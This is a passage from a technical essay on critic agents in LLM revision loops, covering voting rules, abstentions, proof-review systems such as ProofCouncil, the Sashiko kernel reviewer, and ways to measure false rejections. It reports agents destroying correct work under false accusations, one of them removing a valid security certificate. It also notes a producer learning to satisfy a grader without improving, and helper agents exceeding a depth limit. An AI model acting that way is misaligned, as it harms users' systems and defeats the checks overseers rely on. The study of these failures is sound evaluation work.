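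These three cases are a good argument for a second critic but a weak one for unanimity. A majority rule would also have stopped the three attempts, since each had only one approval. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't tell whether the second review needed a different model or the same model would have been enough.

Much rarer failures can still matter under a rule like this. If each of three critics fails to return a verdict 5% of the time, at least one will fail on 14% of the pieces, and the panel will block those pieces even if they are sound. If each critic also had a 15% false-rejection rate, the panel would block 47% of sound work, compared with 39% if every critic always returned a verdict.

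A developer should therefore record an abstention separately from a rejection. If a critic abstains, the system can run it again or call a substitute. If there is still no verdict, the system should hold the work as "not reviewed" and alert someone. Unchecked work still doesn't go out, which is the main benefit of a fail-closed rule, but nobody mistakes a software fault for a defect in the work. The producer also doesn't get a request to revise work that no critic has judged. Park and colleagues made the same distinction when they tested Paimon, discarding and repeating any run that failed for a technical reason.

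### How rejected arguments became shared knowledge

VIVA LA VIDA also saved short results, called lemmas, in a library that later attempts could search. An extractor collected any result that a document both stated and proved. It applied the same rule to proofs and reviews, although reviewers often work through a calculation only to show that an argument fails.

One reviewer pointed out that solving p = 1/2 − p/8 gives p = 4/9, not the 5/8 claimed in a rejected proof. The library stored this correction as an independent result, so a later agent could mistake 4/9 for an established fact about the problem. Other saved lemmas were true but useless, such as the statement that any p between 3/5 and 4/5 is greater than 3/5.

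Of the 93 lemmas, 24 came from reviews of rejected attempts. The library agent cited at least one of these 24 in 174 of its 1,469 answers (12%). Nearly all of those answers went to the run in which GPT-5.4 wrote the proofs. That run never sent an attempt to the panel, so it got these lemmas from reviews of other runs' attempts.

Xu and colleagues did not measure whether these lemmas made later proofs worse. The other 69 lemmas were also unverified, because they came from attempts that the panel had not approved. The lemmas from reviews differed in that they no longer carried any indication that they were part of a refutation. The simplest remedy is to keep reviews out of the library. If the reviews contain useful results, the system can instead label each result with the argument it was meant to refute and show the label whenever an agent retrieves the result.

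### What happens to sound work after a rejection

Farrag tested 406 fixes that critics had proposed for programs labeled correct, to see what would happen if a producer acted on false rejections. Of these fixes, 50 failed the tests and 21 did not run, a total of 17.5%. Most of those that did not run had changed the function's name or return type.

After Farrag excluded programs that later checks had shown to be defective, 35 of the remaining 121 fixes (29%, 95% interval 14% to 44%) failed or did not run. Under the one-round formula, with this rate and Farrag's other corrected rates, applying every fix would still increase the number of working programs unless more than about 98% of first drafts were already sound. A filter like Jin and Chen's, which keeps the original when the fix fails and the original does not, can also prevent much of the damage.

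Tests can't protect work when the agent can't check the facts that would settle the dispute. Mao and colleagues built 365 tasks of this kind. In one of them, a manager wrongly blames a website's security certificate for an error. The agent can see that the company approved the certificate and that no replacement exists, but it can't see the outside system that would prove the certificate valid. It should keep the certificate and ask for more evidence. GPT-5.6-Sol acknowledged these facts, then removed the certificate and took the site off its secure connection.

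The rate at which agents damaged correct work ranged from 12.5% of runs for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.06% for MiniMax-M2.7. Claude Sonnet 5 cited the evidence for its work in 93% of runs, but still damaged the work in 8% of those. In a revision loop, the producer has usually just finished the work. Agents in that position were 7 percentage points less likely to use the evidence to resist an accusation than agents that had inherited the work with saved notes, although the average harm was about the same.

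Two protections made agents less likely to damage correct work in tests with two models. Without them, this happened in 42% of runs. The rate fell to 13% with an instruction not to undo verified work without new evidence that the agent could check. It fell to 12% with a gate in the harness that held back destructive actions until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed them.

The accusations came from colleagues, files and similar sources, not from critic agents. The damage rates may therefore be too high for a critic that reviews code, because the producer can often check an objection by running the code. Mao and colleagues also tested only false accusations, and the same protections could lead an agent to keep defective work.

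### Critics with and without memory

*ProofCouncil* describes a longer revision loop, in which one agent writes a proof and a critic reviews each version. Both run on GPT-5.5-Pro. The proof-writing agent can also ask a council of three models for advice or have another agent do calculations.

The critic normally remembers earlier rounds, so it can check whether the author has dealt with its objections. But a critic may also come to accept an argument because it has seen it so often, so the system brings in a fresh critic every three rounds. If a critic with memory accepts a proof, a fresh critic must also accept it before the system treats the problem as solved.

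ProofCouncil entered the second round of FirstProof, a competition with ten research problems whose solutions were not public. Expert referees judged six of its solutions correct or in need of only minor revisions, the best result of any participating team. Repeated connection failures kept it from submitting anything for one of the other four.

On problem 10, the critic with memory accepted seven versions of the solution, and a fresh critic rejected all seven. The referees later found that the solution needed major revisions, so the fresh critic was right. Both critics used the same model, which suggests that the history of the discussion had made the critic with memory too lenient.

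A critic whose memory has been cleared still has the blind spots of its underlying model. On problem 8, a fresh critic accepted a wrong proof that relied on a technical claim its cited references didn't support. When the developers later asked GPT-5.5-Pro to examine the proof again, it partly identified the weak point but still recommended only minor revisions. It recognized how serious the gap was only after seeing a human solution.

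On problem 3, ProofCouncil's critic rejected the solution at every stage. ProofCouncil submitted it anyway, and the referees judged it correct up to minor revisions. The critic may have found real but small faults and been wrong only in rejecting the proof because of them. If ProofCouncil had withheld every solution its critic rejected, it would have lost one of its six successes.

The developers had also tried ProofCouncil on 33 other problems before the competition. A model that reviewed the logs found that the author often kept patching one part of a proof without getting closer to a complete solution. A critic that only reports the next gap may encourage this, because each patch looks like progress even when the approach is hopeless. The developers suggest running several attempts in parallel to explore different approaches, but this would cost much more.

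Thirty of those problems came from researchers, who sent back 21 reviews. They judged five solutions complete and two promising, and found useful progress in eight more. None reported a false proof of the stated problem, but two solutions answered an easier question than the one asked. The critic works from the same problem statement as the author, so it can misread the problem in the same way.

ProofCouncil's competition run cost about $350 per problem and solved six of the nine problems for which it submitted an answer. Sending each problem to GPT-5.5-Pro in a single request cost about $12 per problem and solved four of those nine. ProofCouncil therefore cost about $1,500 for each additional solution. That may be cheap for a new mathematical result, but a difference of two problems could easily be chance, and the money also paid for the author, the council and the calculations.

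### When the loop should end

Revising until the critic accepts the work gives a defective piece many chances to pass. If a critic catches a defect 90% of the time and its errors are independent, a defect that the producer never repairs has a 41% chance of getting through at least once in five rounds. Requiring a second, independent critic to confirm each acceptance lowers the chance to 5%. Shared errors would make the second critic less useful, but ProofCouncil's fresh critic stopped all seven mistaken acceptances on problem 10.

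A revision loop may also never settle. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) withdraws an earlier claim to have proved that a writer and a critic always converge on one final text. The proof required a mathematical property that language models don't have. Every loop therefore needs a limit on rounds or spending.

Published limits on revision rounds are fairly low. *SciDER* allows two retries by default, and *CUA-Gym* (2026), which describes a system for creating computer-use tasks, allows five rounds. *CUA-Gym* reports that most of the tasks still failing after five rounds had ambiguous instructions or no possible solution, so more revision would not have helped. The system passes these tasks to a later stage that tries to fill the gaps they leave in its collection.

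A developer can also stop the loop when revisions no longer change much. *AstroReview* (2025) describes agents that review and improve proposals for telescope time. The loop ends when the new text is nearly the same as the old one and its score has risen by less than one point. The developers had seen authors make superficial edits and reviewers repeat essentially the same comments. But a producer may leave its work unchanged because the objection is false, so a stalled loop should lead to a decision about the objection, not automatic rejection.

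The last version isn't necessarily the best, whatever ends the loop. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that revises other agents' prompts and, after three failed attempts, restores the last version known to work. The paper also warns that a retry loop can teach the producer to satisfy the grader without doing the task any better.

Developers should test that a limit works with every model they use. VIVA LA VIDA was supposed to let agents create helpers, which could create their own helpers, to a maximum depth of five. The limit held when GPT-5.4 wrote the proofs, but with Gemini the depth reached 108, and nothing in the output showed this.

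### New objections and the right to reply

A critic may raise a false objection each time it rereads the work. If the chance is 15% per reading and the readings are independent, four readings will produce at least one false objection 48% of the time. A rule like the IESG's, which discourages new issues about unchanged text, would reduce this risk. The critic could still pursue its earlier objections and examine the producer's changes, including their effects on other parts of the work. It could object to unchanged parts only if it had new evidence, such as a failing test, or if the defect could do serious harm.

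The rule can let real defects through, because a critic often misses them on its first reading. ProofCouncil's fresh critic was useful because it could ignore what earlier rounds had accepted. One compromise is to allow a single fresh review at the end and require a failing case for any new blocking objection.

The producer also needs to be able to reply to objections, as IETF authors can. It could attach evidence against an objection, such as the output of the disputed function, and a separate decider could then dismiss the objection. If the producer can only revise or face another rejection, it has a strong reason to change work that was already sound.

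A reply to an objection should meet the same standard of evidence as the objection itself. Otherwise a confident dismissal could cause a real bug to be ignored, as it did in Qiu and Gill's experiment. Allowing one evidence-based reply to each objection before making a decision would probably prevent most endless arguments. There seems to be no controlled test of a right of reply or a limit on new objections for critic agents, so developers should check whether these rules let more defects through.

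Some disputes will remain unresolved. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) recommends naming the possible end states in advance and never counting an error as a success. VIVA LA VIDA shows that an error shouldn't count as a rejection either. A loop could use the following end states.

| What happened | Recorded result | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The critics accepted the work | Accepted | Release it, with a person's approval if the action is irreversible |
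| A check confirmed a defect that the producer couldn't repair | Rejected | Try another producer or approach |
| The producer and critic still disagree | Disputed | Ask a separate decider or a person to rule on the objection |
| A critic returned no verdict | Not reviewed | Repeat the review and alert the operator |
| The loop reached its limit on rounds or spending | Unfinished | Restore the last version known to work and report what remains |

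A split vote can also be a reason to ask a person. Suppose the three independent critics from the first table pass work if they all accept it, block it if they all reject it, and otherwise send it to a person who always decides correctly. The system would wrongly block 0.3% of sound work and pass 0.1% of defective work. But if 10 of 100 pieces were defective, the person would have to review 37 of the 100, so this is practical only for valuable work or for critics with lower error rates.

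### Whether critics become stricter as defects grow rare

People may widen their idea of a problem as real problems disappear. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), David Levari and colleagues had participants decide whether dots were blue or purple. When blue dots became rare, participants began calling some purple dots blue. In similar experiments, participants began seeing neutral faces as threatening and harmless research proposals as unethical. The effect with the dots persisted even when the researchers warned participants about it and paid them to resist it.

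Once the producer has repaired the serious faults, a critic in a revision loop might start objecting to trivial ones. That would be a mistake, because when defects are rarer, work the critic is unsure about is more likely to be sound.

It is unclear whether language models behave this way. Farrag's and Mahmud's critics reviewed each piece separately, so they couldn't detect that defects were becoming rarer. A critic that remembers earlier rounds could detect this. But even if it raised more trivial objections over time, the cause might be an instruction to keep finding problems.

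To separate these explanations, a developer could give the same critic two long series of programs, each in a single conversation with the same instructions. The share of defective programs would stay at half in the first series and fall from half to one in twenty in the second. Both series would include the same borderline but sound programs near the end. If the critic rejected more of these in the second series, it would be applying a broader definition of a defect as defects became rarer, much as Levari's participants did with blue dots.

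## Measuring over-rejection in a running system

When a critic rejects work in daily use, people seldom find out whether the work was sound, because the producer revises or abandons it and nobody goes back to the original. To learn whether a critic over-rejects, a developer therefore has to give it work of known quality. Live signals, such as how often people act on the critic's comments, are easier to collect but much harder to interpret.

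### Building the test sets

The developer needs a known-good set to measure the false-rejection rate and a set of defective work to measure the catch rate. Both should resemble the work the critic normally reviews. The known-good set should also include sound work that looks unusual, such as an answer in a format the task allows but the producer rarely uses.

It can be hard to find work that is known to be sound. Sashiko is an AI system that reviews proposed changes to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. In *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, Gushchin (2026) asked for a "vetted set of officially perfect commits" (recorded code changes) to help measure its false alarms. Lorenzo Stoakes, a kernel maintainer, doubted that such commits exist, and Gushchin agreed in *Re: Introduce Sashiko* (Gushchin, 2026).

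A change belongs in the known-good set if it meets its requirements and has no defect that would justify blocking it, even if it could be improved. Code that people have used heavily for a year without having to repair it is a good candidate. Some of it will still be defective, as Farrag's label audit showed, so a person should check every item that the critic rejects and a sample of those it accepts.

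The easiest way to build the defective set is to copy sound items and plant one defect in each copy. If the critic rejects both the copy and the original, it may not have noticed the defect. But planted defects tend to be too easy to find. Mahmud had twelve models review two kinds of bug in the same 42 circuit designs. In 504 reviews of each kind, the models missed real bugs written by language models 28 times and simple planted ones, such as a swapped operator, 9 times. The set should therefore include real mistakes the producer has made.

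The developer also has to confirm that the items labeled defective are defective. Mahmud began with 120 pairs of designs and found six "buggy" designs that worked correctly but failed their tests because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for 59 apparent misses, the same number as the other 114 buggy designs combined.

### Running the test

The developer should run each item through the whole system, including the code that reads the critic's verdict, with the normal settings. Testing the model alone would miss faults like the unreadable verdicts that VIVA LA VIDA recorded as refusals. The developer should count abstentions separately, and count a catch only if the critic identifies the actual defect.

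Running the critic several times on each item shows whether its verdict is stable. If it rejects a sound item one time in five, a single run will probably not show the problem.

Extra runs cannot replace extra items, however. When Mahmud sampled five answers per item from three models, 93–94% of items received five identical verdicts. Five runs of 60 items produce 300 verdicts, but they estimate the average false-rejection rate only slightly more precisely than one run would. The developer should average the runs for each item and treat the 60 items as the sample.

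If a critic rejects none of the 60 sound items, its true false-rejection rate could still be about 5%, because a critic with that rate has a 4.6% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of rejecting none of them. As a rule of thumb, a critic that makes no false rejections on n sound items could have a true rate as high as 3/n. It therefore takes about 300 sound items, with none rejected, to show that the rate is below 1%.

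If the critic rejects 6 of the 60, the measured rate is 10% and the 95% interval is roughly 5% to 20%. A developer who has calculated that any rate above 15% is over-rejection can't tell from this result whether the critic is acceptable. With 30 rejections in 300 items, the measured rate would still be 10%, but the interval would be about 7% to 14%, which is just below the developer's limit. The catch rate needs its own interval, based on the number of defective items.

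The developer should repeat the test after every change of model or prompt and compare the verdicts item by item. Suppose the critic rejected 6 of the 60 sound items with the old prompt, and with a new prompt rejects only 2 of those 6 and no others. Four verdicts have changed, all for the better, but this is weak evidence of an improvement. If the new prompt made no real difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of all four going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%. With six changes in the same direction, the probability would be about 3%.

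A provider may update a hosted model without the developer changing anything, so it makes sense to run the test on a schedule as well. The developer should set some items aside while adjusting the prompt, because a prompt that does well on 60 familiar items may do worse on new ones.

### How much critics differ

One critic's error rates don't reliably predict another's. Under the same instructions, the twelve models in Mahmud's study rejected from 2% to 59% of the correct designs, depending on the model. Altogether they made 325 false rejections and missed 59 bugs.

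Measuring only catch rates would not have revealed these differences in over-rejection. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 31B each missed 4 of the 114 buggy designs, but rejected 2, 33 and 44 of the 114 correct ones, respectively. Gemini 3.8 Flash missed no bugs and rejected 15 correct designs.

A developer who chooses Haiku also can't assume a false-rejection rate of 2%. Haiku falsely rejected 2 of 114 designs, which gives a 95% interval of 0.2% to 6.2%. The designs were short, and most came from a public collection that the models may have seen in training. The rate could be higher on a company's own designs, especially long ones, since Mahmud found that longer designs with several interacting parts drew the most false rejections.

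The benchmark also shows why it is useful to check items that every critic gets wrong. Only one design was misjudged by all twelve models, and the cause was a mismatch between the specification and the reference design.

### Limiting false alarms during a run

Some verifiers score an agent's run after every action so the system can stop a failing run early. Each score is another chance for a false alarm, as it is when a critic rereads the same work. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to limit false alarms over a whole run, however long it lasts.

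The developer first collects completed runs, records the verifier's scores and whether each run succeeded, and splits the runs into two groups. The developer uses one group to train a simple classifier for each step. From the scores so far, the classifier estimates g, the probability that the run will succeed. The method then calculates

M = (1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π),

where π is the share of runs that succeed. M estimates how many times more likely these scores are in a failing run than in a successful one. Suppose 75% of runs succeed. If g is 50% after the third action, M is 1 × 3 = 3. If g falls to 25% after the fifth, M rises to 9.

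The developer sets the threshold using the successful runs in the other group. They find the highest value that M reached in each run and choose a threshold that few of these values exceed. In use, the system flags a run as soon as M passes the threshold. Using the highest value from each run accounts for the system checking M repeatedly.

The threshold also has to allow for chance in which runs were sampled. To be 95% sure that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, the method needs at least 59 successful runs, for the same reason that a developer needs about 60 sound items with no false rejections to rule out a rate above 5%. With 59 runs, the threshold is the highest value of M in any of them. With 200, it is the fifth-highest value, which would have flagged only 4 of the 200 runs. With fewer than 59, the method sets an infinite threshold, which meets the false-alarm limit but catches no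 failures, so the developer still has to measure the catch rate.

Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six sets of questions and mathematics problems. The table shows results from HotpotQA, a question-answering set, with false alarms limited to 40%. Most developers would want a much lower limit.

| Method | Failing runs flagged | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's scores with a fixed cutoff | 84% | 60% |
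| Verifier's scores with a threshold from successful runs | 36% | 12% |
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |

The fixed cutoff exceeded the limit. The other two methods stayed within it, but E-valuator caught more than twice as many failing runs because it used the whole sequence of scores.

Stopping flagged runs can lower accuracy substantially even when the system stays within the limit. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, it saved 16% of the tokens but lowered accuracy from 57% to 49%, a loss of about one correct answer in seven.

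The guarantee assumes that future successful runs will resemble the ones used to set the threshold. A developer needs to collect new runs if the producer, the critic or the mix of tasks changes, or if the producer is allowed to see the scores and react to them. The limit is also an average, so false alarms could still be common on one kind of task. Once the system stops flagged runs, nobody learns which of them would have succeeded. A developer can let a random few finish to check that the limit still holds.

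### What signals from daily use miss

A common measure of a deployed critic is how often its comments lead to a change, which was 52.7% for OpenAI's code reviewer. Let v be the share of comments that are right, a the share of right comments that people act on, and b the share of wrong comments that they act on. The share of comments that lead to a change is then

v·a + (1 − v)·b.

The same 52.7% is consistent with very different critics, depending on a and b.

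| Right comments acted on (a) | Wrong comments acted on (b) | Implied share of right comments (v) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 88% |
| 90% | 10% | 53% |
| 70% | 40% | 42% |

If a producer obeys every comment, a and b are both 100%, and the critic gets a perfect score even if all its comments are wrong. A developer can estimate b by giving the producer false objections to known-good work in a test environment. If b is close to a, the share of comments that lead to a change is almost useless for judging the critic.

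Trębacz and colleagues also report that over 80% of reactions to the reviewer's comments were positive. This figure includes only people who chose to react, and someone who ignores a wrong comment may not leave a reaction.

OpenHands, which makes software for coding agents, measures its review bot's precision as the share of its suggestions that developers adopt. In *The Verification Stack*, Wang and Smith (2026) explain that a language model lists the suggestions on each pull request (a proposed code change) and decides whether the merged code reflects them. A pull request with no suggestions counts as 100% precision. If the bot makes no suggestions on five pull requests and developers adopt half its suggestions on each of five others, its average precision is 75%. It would be 100% if the bot never commented.

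The other OpenHands measure is the share of all adopted suggestions that came from the bot rather than from people. This share can rise because human reviewers comment less, even if the bot's suggestions are no better. OpenHands also offers a tool that has an agent fix whatever the reviewers flag and repeat until every check passes. As developers use this tool more, adoption becomes weaker evidence that the suggestions were right.

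Wang and Smith report that the average time to merge a change fell by 58% after the bot was introduced. This is weak evidence against severe over-rejection. A bot that often blocked good work would probably slow merging, but better coding agents or other changes at OpenHands could also have sped up the work over the same period.

If producers can appeal, the developer can also count how many objections a separate decider overturns. This count depends heavily on how often producers appeal. Suppose 40 of a critic's 100 objections are false and the decider is always right. The decider will overturn 30 objections if the producer appeals 30 of the false ones, but only 2 if the producer appeals 2 of them. To correct for this, the developer can send the decider a random sample of the objections that producers didn't appeal.

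Sorting rejections by stated reason can show where to look for a fault. Mahmud found three recurring causes of false rejections: misapplied rules of the hardware language, invented requirements, such as ones about timing, and objections to newer but legal syntax. A developer could address each with a specific instruction. But the reasons alone don't show which rejections are false, because a common reason may reflect a mistake the producer often makes.

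### What Sashiko's developers and users report

Sashiko's results show how much easier it is to measure catches than false alarms. Gushchin tested it on 1,000 recent kernel bugs that developers had later fixed, and it found 53% of them. The sample contained only bugs that human reviewers had missed, so it can't show whether Sashiko is better than people at finding bugs in general.

The project has only a rough estimate of its false-alarm rate. Its documentation, Linux Foundation's *Sashiko*, puts the rate "well within 20% range" based on limited manual reviews, and describes most of the false alarms as a gray zone. According to *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), Andrew Morton, who wants to make Sashiko mandatory for reviewing the kernel's memory-management code, cited a hit rate of about 60%. Stoakes objected that the figure counted reviews instead of individual comments.

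The hit rate can be much higher per review than per comment. If Sashiko writes ten reviews with two comments each, and six of the reviews each identify one real bug, the hit rate is 60% per review but only 30% per comment. Some of the other comments may be true but trivial rather than false, so the 20% estimate doesn't necessarily conflict with Morton's figure.

*What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* also sorted 466 of Sashiko's findings by subject, using a program that searched for telltale phrases. About 72% concerned the submitted patch, 12% concerned its interaction with existing code, and 9% concerned bugs that predated it. Those older bugs appeared in only 19% of reviews, where they took up 28% of the text on average. Even if such a finding is correct, blocking the patch over it would be a false rejection if the patch neither caused the bug nor made it worse. The analysis did not check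 whether the findings were correct.

Users disagree about how serious the false alarms are. pbonzini (2026), in *Everyone insane or what?*, reports that most of the developers they had discussed it with found the rate acceptable, and adds that human reviewers also raise false positives, which people call questions. In another discussion, iabervon worried that a critic could find half the bugs in some code and still make the code worse, if convincing false alarms led developers to add twice as many. Paf (2026), in *False positive identification rate*, thought this overblown because they had never seen Sashiko be wrong when it insisted that something was a bug.

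By November, at least one maintainer was changing code to satisfy AI reviewers. Lougher (2026), in *Squashfs*, describes choosing 16-bit variables so that the AI reviewers would stop warning about numbers growing too large. A human reviewer then objected to the 16-bit variables, and Lougher complained of "an endless cycle of changes which get nowhere". A count of comments that led to changes would include the switch to 16-bit variables as a success for the AI reviewers. But the same set of patches fixed real faults, some of which could have let unprivileged users read protected files, so the AI reports that prompted the patches were at least partly useful.

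Developers' replies are probably more useful than any of these counts, because they often explain why a comment was wrong. According to Gushchin, Chris Mason, who wrote Sashiko's original prompts, used such replies to improve them for several parts of the kernel. Gushchin also thought the prompts had at first avoided false positives but missed real problems as a result. Anyone who tunes a critic this way should measure its catch rate again afterwards, because the replies only cover comments the critic made, not problems it missed.

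### Finding the cause of a problem

A critic can also stop objecting because of a fault. Suppose a code change accidentally turns off all blocking objections about unsafe sequencing. The system will block fewer plans, and the producer will appear to have improved.

To detect this, the developer can keep a known-bad plan for each class of objection that may block work, and submit all of them after every change. For example, the plan that loses a shop's orders during a database move should be blocked for unsafe sequencing, because an unrelated objection could hide a miss. The system should also pass a corrected plan in which the shop takes no orders during the move. This second test catches a critic that blocks everything. One miss proves little, since the critic's output varies, but three in a row are stronger evidence of a problem. If the critic normally catches the defect 90% of the time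 and its errors are independent, the chance of three misses in a row is one in a thousand.

The table gives tests for this fault and for other common symptoms.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| The system never approves anything | The system counts missing verdicts as refusals, the critic applies an impossible condition, or all the work is defective | Submit known-good work and read the critic's raw output. If the critic approves but the system blocks, the fault is in the code or the voting rule. If the critic rejects, compare its reason with the requirements. |
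| The critic raises new complaints each round | The prompt demands objections, the critic notices different things on each reading, or the revisions add defects | Submit one unchanged, known-good version several times. If new complaints still appear, the revisions aren't the cause. Then remove any quota and repeat. |
| Verdicts flip between acceptance and rejection | The work is borderline, the critic is guessing, or the model or prompt has changed | Run clear and borderline items ten times each with the same model and prompt. Flips on clear items suggest guessing. If verdicts are stable within each batch but differ between batches run on different days, look for a change in the model or its settings. |
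| One reason accounts for most rejections | The critic has invented a requirement or misapplied a rule, or the producer keeps making the same mistake | Check a random sample of those objections against the requirements, and run their failing cases on the original work. |
| One class of blocking objection disappears | The producer has stopped making that mistake, a change has disabled the class, or the critic now files the objection elsewhere | Submit the known-bad item for that class several times. If the system blocks it for the right reason, the producer has probably improved. If not, read the critic's output to see whether it missed the defect, changed the label or raised an objection that the code discarded. |
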